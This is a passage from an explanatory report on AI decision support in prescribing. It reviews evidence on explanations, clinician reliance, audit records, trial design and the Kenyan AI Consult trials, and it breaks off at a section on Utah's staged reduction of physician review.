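The AI's advice had a clear effect, but adding an explanation did not increase it. Doctors took an average of 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 without it, a difference that could be due to chance, so they probably didn't study the explanation for long. Some commented that the inputs it listed made little physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommendation alone may have persuaded every doctor who could be persuaded.

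The experiment measured only how far the doses moved. If the explanation had led doctors to follow good recommendations more closely and bad ones less closely, the average change could have stayed the same. The researchers also acknowledge that a list of inputs is one of the most basic kinds of explanation.

Their companion study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), looked directly at unsafe advice. It analysed how the 19 doctors who wore eye-tracking glasses in the simulated intensive care unit used the AI's explanations. The screen showed four explanations at once: similar training cases, the difference in expected benefit between options, predicted mortality, and the inputs with the most weight.

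Doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra glances went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 glances with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore found no clear sign that doctors used the explanations to find the fault in unsafe advice, though it was too small to rule out a moderate increase in glances at them. Because the doctors saw all four explanations together, the study also can't show how any one of them would work alone.

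In both studies, doctors' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their behaviour. In the 2023 experiment, doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than those who didn't. In the simulation, doctors rated the similar cases at 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. Yet the similar cases attracted the most attention of the four types of explanation, relative to the space they took up on the screen.

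*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024) examined how physicians chose treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians considered a model more reliable after reading how its developers had validated it, but most could not describe the validation afterwards. A hospital that surveys its staff to choose explanations may therefore pick the most reassuring ones.

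### Antidepressants and antibiotics

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, compared correct and incorrect advice on antidepressants. They gave 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 written cases each. Five cases came without advice, and 12 came with a simulated AI recommendation, which was wrong in a third of those 12. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

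The recommendations came with no explanation or one of three kinds. The first, a placebo, contained only the statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The second listed four items from the patient's history that had influenced the prediction. The third gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Five specialists had already rated the possible drugs, and clinicians scored 1 for choosing a drug rated best, 0.5 for one rated fair and 0 for one rated poor. Without advice, clinicians averaged 0.357.

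| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Items from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations brought scores with wrong advice back up to 0.357, the score without advice. Scores were lowest with the list of history items, and only that score was clearly below the score without advice. But the four scores with wrong advice did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't prove that the list was worse than no explanation. The prescribing rules, the easiest explanation to check, had the highest score, which is encouraging but could be due to chance.

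None of the explanations did much to help clinicians accept correct advice either. Clinicians would have averaged 0.667 if they had always followed the AI, but they averaged 0.356 with its help, almost the same as without it. They therefore rejected a lot of good advice.

Clinicians may not read an AI's explanations. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) tested 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals on 12 written cases. They decided, with or without an AI's advice, whether each patient could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. When explanations were available, the clinicians opened them only 9% of the time.

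Clinicians could still identify and ignore incorrect advice, so the explanations were probably not what protected them. Many decisions were the same with and without the AI. Where they differed, the AI made clinicians more cautious about switching. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, an account by the research network behind the study, concludes that clinicians value speed, clarity and trust over technical detail when prescribing. However, the 9% is an average, and explanations could still be worth having if clinicians open them mainly when they disagree with the advice. A one-line explanation inside the alert would also be harder to overlook than one on a separate page.

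### Written reasons from language models

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of incorrect advice that they successfully overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. The paper warns against taking these results as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

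If both changes were real, the explanations would improve decisions overall whenever the AI was right more than about a third of the time, as most useful systems would be. But telling people to trust the AI more could have the same effect, so the result is not evidence that anyone checked the reasoning.

The reader's expertise seems to affect whether explanations help. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant benefit.

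A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found that clinicians were more resistant than non-experts. Clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation, and participants often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, one of the researchers suggests that clinicians compare the explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas non-experts use the explanation to form their opinion.

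Other results favour explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasons help physicians verify a diagnosis. In their experiment with radiology cases, physicians were 7.2% more accurate when the model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave no explanation. Step-by-step reasoning also beat a list of possible diagnoses by 9.7%. Unlike a list, it lets physicians look for the faulty step.

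Citations should make written reasons easier to verify. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only the model was right at first.

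| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to rely on sources, because the model was right 93% of the time when most of them thought the sources supported its answer and 66% of the time when they didn't. But physicians usually abandoned a correct judgement when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The label's cutoff of 50 could similarly dissuade a prescriber who was about to reduce the woman's rivaroxaban.

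The table may overstate the effect of citations. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. All the physicians saw sources, so the study can't show how they would have responded to the answers alone.

The study closest to a test of joint approval comes from a hospital in Shanghai. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 past prescriptions. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other had alerts from a small open language model. Each alert described the problem, cited evidence from the drug's package insert and recommended an action.

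| | Flawed prescriptions caught, of 62 | False stops, of 151 sound prescriptions | Average time per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 9 | 2.33 minutes |
| Model alone | 62 | 15 | – |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 | 5 | 1.12 minutes |

With the model, the pharmacists rejected at least 10 of its 15 false alerts and kept all but one of its 62 correct ones. This is what one would expect if clinicians can check the explanations. The evidence was also easy to trust, because the software looked up the package insert by the drug's code instead of relying on the model's memory. The lookup cut the share of prescriptions for which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%.

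However, nobody used the alerts without the evidence, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed. Most of the errors were drugs that did not suit the recorded diagnosis, which a pharmacist can often confirm at a glance. No prescription contained a clinically significant interaction. The model flagged every flawed prescription, so the pharmacists never reviewed a dangerous order that it had approved.

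### Disputing, learning and auditing

Explanations may be worth giving even if they don't make the immediate decision more accurate. They let a clinician contest a verdict by pointing to a specific mistake, and they might teach an inexperienced prescriber something useful for later patients. They also give a hospital a record to examine after an error.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the first two claims. Sixteen kidney and pregnancy specialists used a system that charted each patient's risk over time, listed the factors behind it and let users open the underlying data. Senior clinicians used these features more, often to challenge the AI's logic, while junior clinicians used the system to organise their own analysis.

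The clinicians in the study reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy did not clearly change. The added confidence is therefore a concern, because clinicians who feel surer may stop checking sooner. The study measured time, errors and opinions, so it can't show whether the junior clinicians learned anything that would help them without the AI.

The case for auditing is stronger. Decision2Care, a system Bao and colleagues proposed in November 2026, replaces written reasons with a detailed record. It asks a model a series of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about a patient. The model gives a probability for each option, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. The system saves each question, along with the evidence available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule.

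For a drug order, the system chooses a type of medicine, then a drug and a dose, and checks them against the patient's allergies and kidney function. One patient with appendicitis had a recorded allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor. The system first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone, but its allergy check flagged ceftriaxone as related to cefaclor. The system then chose cefazolin, which the check flagged for the same reason, and finally settled on ciprofloxacin. A reviewer can follow all three choices and both flags.

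A reviewer can also test whether a decision depended on a piece of evidence by removing it and running the decision again. Among the 37 patients with pancreatitis who had the two main blood tests for it, removing those results lowered diagnostic accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source of evidence changed nothing. Removing results for blood salts, kidney function and glucose lowered the average probability of recommending salt replacement by 33 points.

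Bao and colleagues examined the four cases, out of 546 emergency admissions, in which the system was confident and wrong. In each case, its confidence rose sharply after it read one imaging report. Without that report, it reached the correct diagnosis in three of the four. A written explanation that omitted the report would have hidden the cause.

For the woman on rivaroxaban, such a record could show which kidney figure the software used and how it divided its probability between 15 mg and 20 mg. An auditor could replace the eGFR of 53 with the creatinine clearance of 38 and see whether the dose changed. This would reveal that the software had used the wrong measure, even if it had written a persuasive defence of 20 mg. But the test shows only what the verdict depended on, so the auditor still has to know that the label requires creatinine clearance.

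The proposal has other limits. The researchers could find the four errors because they had the recorded diagnoses, whereas a hospital would have to audit a sample of orders or wait for someone to notice a problem. They also tested the system only on past records and did not check whether its confidence was calibrated for the patients it would serve.

The full record is also too long for routine prescribing. The model answered an average of 233 questions for each diagnosis, and a pharmacist spends only seconds on an order. A pharmacist checking rivaroxaban needs one line with the creatinine clearance, the formula used to calculate it and the label's cutoff, though an auditor investigating an error may need every answer.

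## How joint approval is tested, from case vignettes to patient outcomes

An audit record can explain a single decision, but a hospital deciding whether to adopt joint approval also needs to know whether clinicians make fewer errors with the AI than without it, and whether patients do better. Researchers answer these questions with different kinds of study, and a good result in one kind often doesn't predict a good result in another.

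### What each design can show

| Design | What researchers do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective scoring | Run the AI on past prescriptions | How often its verdicts match a reference answer | How clinicians respond to it |
| Silent running | Run the AI on live prescriptions but hide its verdicts | How it copes with live data and how many alerts it would raise | How clinicians respond to it |
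| Case vignettes | Give clinicians written cases with known answers | How right and wrong advice changes decisions | How clinicians act with real patients and a full workload |
| Simulation | Recreate a ward or prescribing screen | How interruptions, time pressure and screen layout change decisions | Whether patients benefit |
| Randomized trial | Assign patients, clinicians or wards by chance to care with or without the AI | Whether the AI changes prescribing or patients' health | Often, why it did or didn't |

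Vignettes are useful because researchers can set the right answer in advance and give the same case to many people. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 vignettes. Panels of doctors rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. But the clinicians and models answered separately, so the study doesn't show what a clinician would do with a model's answer.

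Silent running tests the AI on the messy records it will process in use. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, did this with AI Consult, a language-model tool that warns clinicians about possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a "shadow mode" that logged the alerts without showing them to clinicians in the comparison group. The researchers could compare how often clinicians with and without the tool left a serious alert unresolved.

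Hiding alerts raises an ethical problem. A young adult in the comparison group died after a visit for chest pain and a fast heartbeat. During the visit, the software had silently raised several serious alerts about the heart and lungs. Nobody knows whether showing the alerts would have saved the patient, but a hospital that runs an AI silently needs a rule for when someone must look at its output.

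Some problems appear only when clinicians start using the tool. Penda first planned to run its check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back. Responses also slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, and engineers had to rework it to answer in under three seconds on average. Small live evaluations can find such faults before a large trial. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) reports one such evaluation at two public health facilities in Kenya.

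In a live study without a comparison group, researchers can easily mistake general progress for an effect of the software. HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (2026) covers a trial of decision support for chronic kidney disease at 30 Chinese primary care centres. Diagnosis rates rose by 21.4 percentage points at the centres with the software and by 27.9 points at the centres without it. Kidney specialists had trained the staff in both groups, and the software added no clear benefit.

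### Clinician, AI and pair

A test of joint approval needs to score the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same cases. Comparing the joint score with the clinician's shows whether the AI helps, and comparing it with the AI's shows whether the clinician's review adds anything. The Singapore pharmacist study by Ong and colleagues measured all three, but many studies leave one out.

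Researchers also need to report the pair's results separately for cases in which the AI was right and wrong. Let q be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the pair's accuracy in those cases, and b its accuracy in the others:

pair's accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose clinicians are right 80% of the time when they work alone, 92% when they see a correct AI verdict and 50% when they see an incorrect one. If the AI is right in 90% of the test cases, clinicians using it are right 87.8% of the time, and the software looks helpful. If the researchers plant errors in half of the AI's verdicts, that figure drops to 71%, and the same software looks harmful. Clinicians do better with the AI than alone only if it is right in more than about 71% of cases.

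A single overall score for clinicians working with the AI depends on how many wrong AI verdicts the researchers put in the test. If the study reports separate scores for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong, a hospital can work out the result for its own software's error rate. Clinicians' scores without the AI need the same split, because the cases the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people.

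Researchers should also report missed problems and false stops separately, because a fall in one can offset a rise in the other when they are averaged.

### Why agreement, acceptance and satisfaction are weak outcomes

Agreement with clinicians is easy to measure and often high, but it can be high by chance. Two checkers that each approved 98% of orders at random would agree on about 96% of them. Agreement can also be high because both miss the same problems or because one copied the other. These cautions also apply to the agreement figures from Utah's prescribing pilots.

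Acceptance is no better a measure, because clinicians can accept bad advice, as the prefilled doses showed. FDB, a company that sells drug information, combined related pharmacy alerts into one message for each risk. Its *AMIA Amplify Poster Session* (2026) reports 70% fewer alerts, acceptance of more than 75% of recommended actions, and higher satisfaction among pharmacists. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but these figures don't show whether the combined messages left out a dangerous interaction.

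Patients can be more satisfied when prescribing is worse. Korom and colleagues checked how often patients sought care outside Penda after a visit. Among patients given medicines that the doctors rating the visits judged inappropriate, 7.9% did so, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted a drug they didn't need and were satisfied when they got it.

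Clinicians' satisfaction is similarly limited as evidence. All 36 clinicians who used AI Consult and answered a survey said it improved the quality of their care, but 21 others with access to it did not respond. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the AI responses they rated, though they rated only one in eight.

### AI Consult in nearly 40,000 visits

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult runs in the background and checks the record each time the officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell marks optional advice. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge but can still proceed past. The studies used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

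The first study covered a reported 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 12.7% fewer treatment errors (95% CI 6.8% to 18.3%) and 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors. They avoided a treatment error in about one visit in 14. From these figures, the treatment error rate works out to roughly 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. The raters used a demanding standard and could mark a treatment plan down for missing patient education or follow-up as well as for a wrong drug.

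The raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the improvement could be better record-keeping. Inappropriate prescriptions also became less common. Longer notes don't explain that as easily, although a fuller note can make a drug look better justified.

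The raters often disagreed. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters didn't know which group a visit came from, so their disagreement is unlikely to have created the difference between the groups, but it does make the 57% and 49% uncertain.

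Ratings by language models were more favorable to the tool. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly. A hospital shouldn't rely on one language model to grade the effect of another unless doctors have checked a sample of the ratings.

The colours give some idea of how well the AI performed by itself. The raters found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, 54.0% of those that ended with yellow and 33.6% of those that ended with green. The colours were informative, but an officer who took green as approval would have been wrong, by the raters' standard, in about a third of the green visits.

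Much of the benefit seems to have depended on coaching. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Officers left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as in the comparison group, where officers couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Penda was also fixing slow and unreliable alerts around this time, so coaching may not explain the whole change.

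Visits were also longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they didn't feel better, and the difference could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients had follow-up data.

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. Reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm. They found three cases in the AI group in which the AI failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have taken. In three other cases, the AI gave advice that could have reduced the harm, but the officers did not see it or did not follow it.

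OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded this study and helped to analyse it. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in that trial's analysis.

### The randomized trial of AI Consult

In the 2026 trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether better plans led to better health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347.

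The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as an inappropriate prescription, a missed diagnosis or death. Family doctors judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
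| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

From these counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds were 23% lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% CI 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure.

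The two results can point in opposite directions because the trial randomized officers, not patients, and some clinics contributed far more patients to one group. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics that supply mostly AI patients, the tool will look worse in the raw totals even if it helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

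| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Total | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better at both clinics but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. The adjusted analysis largely compares patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for some officers having more failures than others, whichever group they are in.

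The adjusted figure is the better estimate for this reason. The uneven clinic numbers make the explanation plausible, but proving it would require each clinic's failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it appears, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average. Their range for the overall effect runs from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

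A panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult (95% CI 1.25 to 2.34), and ratings for diagnosis improved by a similar amount. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a higher-rated plan doesn't prove that the patient received better care.

The direct checks on prescribing were less encouraging. There was no clear difference in correct antibiotic use among patients with a fever, at 42% with the tool and 46% without it. This comparison involved only 315 patients, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost $0.04.

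Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool among 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths across both groups. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that the lack of a difference isn't evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

### What happened after 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 494 definitely safe and appropriate and another 424 mostly so, a total of 91.8%. It judged 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and was neutral about the other 40.

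Of the 1,000 cases, officers followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 284. A more accurate model alone might not have changed much, because most of the alerts were already good but most of the responses were inadequate.

The panel's ratings suggest that officers in this trial who partly followed the AI's advice often left out something important, though in some cases an officer may have adopted the useful part of a recommendation. The review covered only red alerts, so it shows how often a serious warning was sound but not how many dangerous prescriptions the AI marked green.

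### How many patients a trial needs

Treatment failure was rare in both groups, which made any improvement hard to detect. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the trial needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005², or about 10,800 patients per group.

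The number rises when a trial randomizes clinicians, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Researchers multiply n by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ measures how similar the results of one clinician's patients are. The plan for the Kenyan trial had 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5. Multiplying 10,800 patients per group by 1.5 gives 16,200. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients raises the number to 18,000 per group, or 36,000 in all.

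Agweyu and colleagues had planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which requires only about 2,300 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. Halving the failure rate was an optimistic target for a tool that gives advice.

Enrolling more patients with the same officers would not have solved the problem. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer implies a ρ of about 0.0056. At that ρ, 50 officers provide no more information than about 8,900 unrelated patients (50 ÷ 0.0056), however many patients they see, which is fewer than the 10,800 needed. A trial able to detect a fall to 1.5% would need about 400 officers with 90 patients each.

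Deaths and hospital admissions are even rarer. Simulations for the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting a modest change in them would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

Changes in prescribing are much easier to detect. Los Angeles Times' *EHR Behavioral Prompts Increase Medication Deprescribing in Older Adults* covers a US trial of non-AI reminders to stop or reduce sedatives and similar drugs. Doctors did so for 36.8% of patients when they received one type of reminder and 26.8% when they received none. By the same formula, detecting that difference requires about 340 patients per group before adjusting for clustering.

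Trials also need to test whether better prescribing improves patients' health. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023) studied 5,060 hospital patients who had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and were taking a drug that might worsen it. Alerts raised the share of patients whose doctors stopped such a drug within a day from 55.9% to 61.1%. The share who got worse, needed dialysis or died was 23.1% with alerts and 25.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors stopped a drug for only about 5 more patients in 100, so even if stopping helped those patients, the overall effect might have been too small to measure.

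### Two trials to prevent kidney injury

Two trials reported in 2026 used software to find hospital patients at risk of acute kidney injury and had a human expert advise the patients' doctors. Neither the software nor the expert could block a prescription, but both trials tested a sequence that joint approval also depends on, in which the AI flags a patient, an expert recommends a change, and the prescriber decides.

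*Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 180 patients at the University of Chicago whom a learned risk score had flagged before their creatinine rose. For 89 of them, a kidney specialist visited, wrote structured advice about drugs, fluids and diet, and spoke to each patient's doctors within six hours. The other 91 received usual care.

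The trial found no benefit from early advice. Over a week, the peak change in creatinine averaged a rise of 0.04 mg/dL with early advice and a fall of 0.03 mg/dL without it (p = 0.30). Kidney injury developed in 42% of patients with early advice and 36% without it. The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a 62% reduction in moderate or severe injury, so it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

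The risk score worked as intended, since 16.1% of the patients developed moderate or severe injury, compared with the 12% predicted from earlier data. But doctors fully followed only 19 of 56 recommendations to stop a drug and 10 of 32 to change a dose. Across all recommendations on drugs and fluids, they fully followed 41% in the early group and 68% in the usual-care group. The usual-care figure comes from 22 recommendations, mostly for patients whose kidneys were already injured, so that advice probably seemed more urgent.

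Low uptake may explain the lack of benefit, but the advice itself may also do little for patients whose kidneys are still healthy. Earlier trials had mixed results. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a doctor and a pharmacist sent advice about hospital patients with kidney injury. According to Churpek and colleagues, about half of the trial's 4,003 patients were in the advice group and the rest had usual care. Doctors followed 33.8% of the recommendations, and the advice group did no better. Churpek and colleagues also describe a trial of 1,180 surgical patients whom a urine test had identified as at risk, in which a package of preventive care reduced moderate or severe kidney injury from 22.3% to 14.4%. Staff delivered the full package to 47% of patients in the treatment group and 5% in the other, a far larger difference in care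 than most alert trials achieve.

The second trial, MEnD-AKI, comes closer to joint approval of a prescription. A deep-learning model predicted each patient's risk of moderate or severe kidney injury within 48 hours. A pharmacist reviewed the case and sent the doctor recommendations about the patient's drugs "for consideration and approval", according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Multi-hospital Electronic Decision Support for Drug-associated Acute Kidney Injury (MEnD-AKI)*. Doctors in the comparison group received only the hospital's usual kidney alert, which gave no specific advice.

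The trial ended in July 2025, and its lead researcher presented the results at a conference in October 2026. *AI Alerts Did Not Reduce Kidney Events, With Sandra Kane-Gill, PharmD, MS* (Kane-Gill, 2026) reports on 5,939 patients in 38 hospital services. The 698 participants in the trial's registry entry are doctors, not patients. The main outcome, measured within 30 days, was death, new dialysis or a final creatinine at least 50% above the patient's reference level.

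That outcome occurred in 50.8% of patients with the pharmacist service and 42.9% without it. The raw odds ratio of about 1.37 suggests harm, but patients in the pharmacist group were older and more often had chronic kidney disease, heart failure and diabetes. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.05 (95% CI 0.82 to 1.35). If the rate without the service is 42.9%, this interval corresponds to a rate with the service of between about 38% and 50%. The trial therefore found no benefit, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

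Kane-Gill and her colleagues point to two problems with the advice doctors received. Pharmacists sent it by email instead of telephoning, and many alerts gave doctors nothing to act on. A hospital could have both problems even with a far better model.

### A test for interactions and kidney dosing

None of these trials tested an AI that checks drug interactions and dosing for kidney function before the first dose. A hospital could test one in four steps, and the AI would have to pass each step before starting the next.

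**1. The hospital fixes the standard.** It records the version of the AI and its instructions, along with the label, kidney formula and other reference points listed earlier. If the supplier changes the model, the hospital repeats at least step 2.

In the second stage, a silent trial, the AI checks every order for selected drugs, such as anticoagulants, for a month or more without showing staff its verdicts. Two pharmacists then judge every order it flagged and a random sample of those it passed, without seeing the AI's verdicts or each other's. If they find no serious errors in 1,500 passed orders, the true rate of serious errors among passed orders is probably below 0.2%. Throughout the trial, a separate pharmacist monitors the AI's alerts and calls the ward at once if one concerns a life-threatening error.

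**3. Test clinicians with and without the AI.** Sixty pharmacists and prescribers each review 50 cases, half of them with the AI's verdict. The cases with and without the AI are of equal difficulty and come in random order. Versions of the 82-year-old woman's prescription could supply all five types of case:

| Prescription, with a creatinine clearance of 38 mL/min | AI's verdict | Correct response under the US label |
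|---|---|---|
| Rivaroxaban 20 mg for atrial fibrillation | Reduce to 15 mg | Reduce |
| Rivaroxaban 20 mg for atrial fibrillation | Approve, because the eGFR is 53 | Reduce |
| Rivaroxaban 20 mg for a leg clot, after the first three weeks | Reduce to 15 mg | Keep 20 mg |
| Rivaroxaban 15 mg for atrial fibrillation | Approve | Approve |
| Erythromycin added to rivaroxaban 15 mg | Object | Ask why it is needed, choose another antibiotic, or record why the benefit justifies the risk |

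With five cases of each type per person, each row yields 300 decisions with the AI and 300 without it. That is enough to estimate a rate to within about 6 percentage points, though the margin is somewhat wider because one person's decisions resemble each other. The AI is wrong in two of the five rows, far more often than it should be in use, so the hospital combines the results with the error rates from the silent run.

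Suppose the silent run shows that 200 of 10,000 orders are flawed and the AI flags 160 of them. If clinicians act on 95% of the correct alerts but catch only half of the flawed orders that the AI passes, the pair catches 172. Clinicians who catch 70% when working alone would catch 140. The AI would help overall even though it made clinicians worse at finding the errors it missed. The hospital does the same calculation for false stops.

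Clinicians may pay closer attention in a test where so many orders are flawed. Each person should therefore review 200 orders, only four of them flawed, at normal working speed in a second session.

The hospital runs a trial that randomly assigns wards or pharmacists to use the AI or continue with the existing alerts, and balances the groups across sites. Reviewers who don't know which group a case came from check whether an error remained when the patient received the first dose. The advice has to reach the prescriber before that dose, on the ordering screen or by telephone.

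Concentrating on borderline patients keeps the trial manageable. If 20% of orders for these patients were flawed, the trial would need about 900 orders per group to detect a fall to 15%, or 1,350 with a design effect of 1.5. The researchers would also record false stops, delayed doses, how often prescribers followed the advice, and how long each review took. They would publish raw and adjusted results, with the counts for each ward.

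They would monitor bleeding, clots and kidney injury for signs of harm, but one hospital would probably have too few patients to show a benefit. If 1.3% of patients on anticoagulants have a clot each year, as in the Korean study, detecting a fall to 1.0% would require following almost 20,000 patients per group for a year. Hospitals would have to pool their results, using the same standard and the same version of the AI.

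## How human review is reduced in stages when AI issues prescriptions

Utah is testing joint approval on real patients and plans to remove the clinician's approval in stages. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs software that assesses prescription renewal requests. At first, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are good enough, the software will send renewals by itself and physicians will check them afterwards. Utah waived the legal requirements that would normally prohibit this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

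### From the request to the pharmacy

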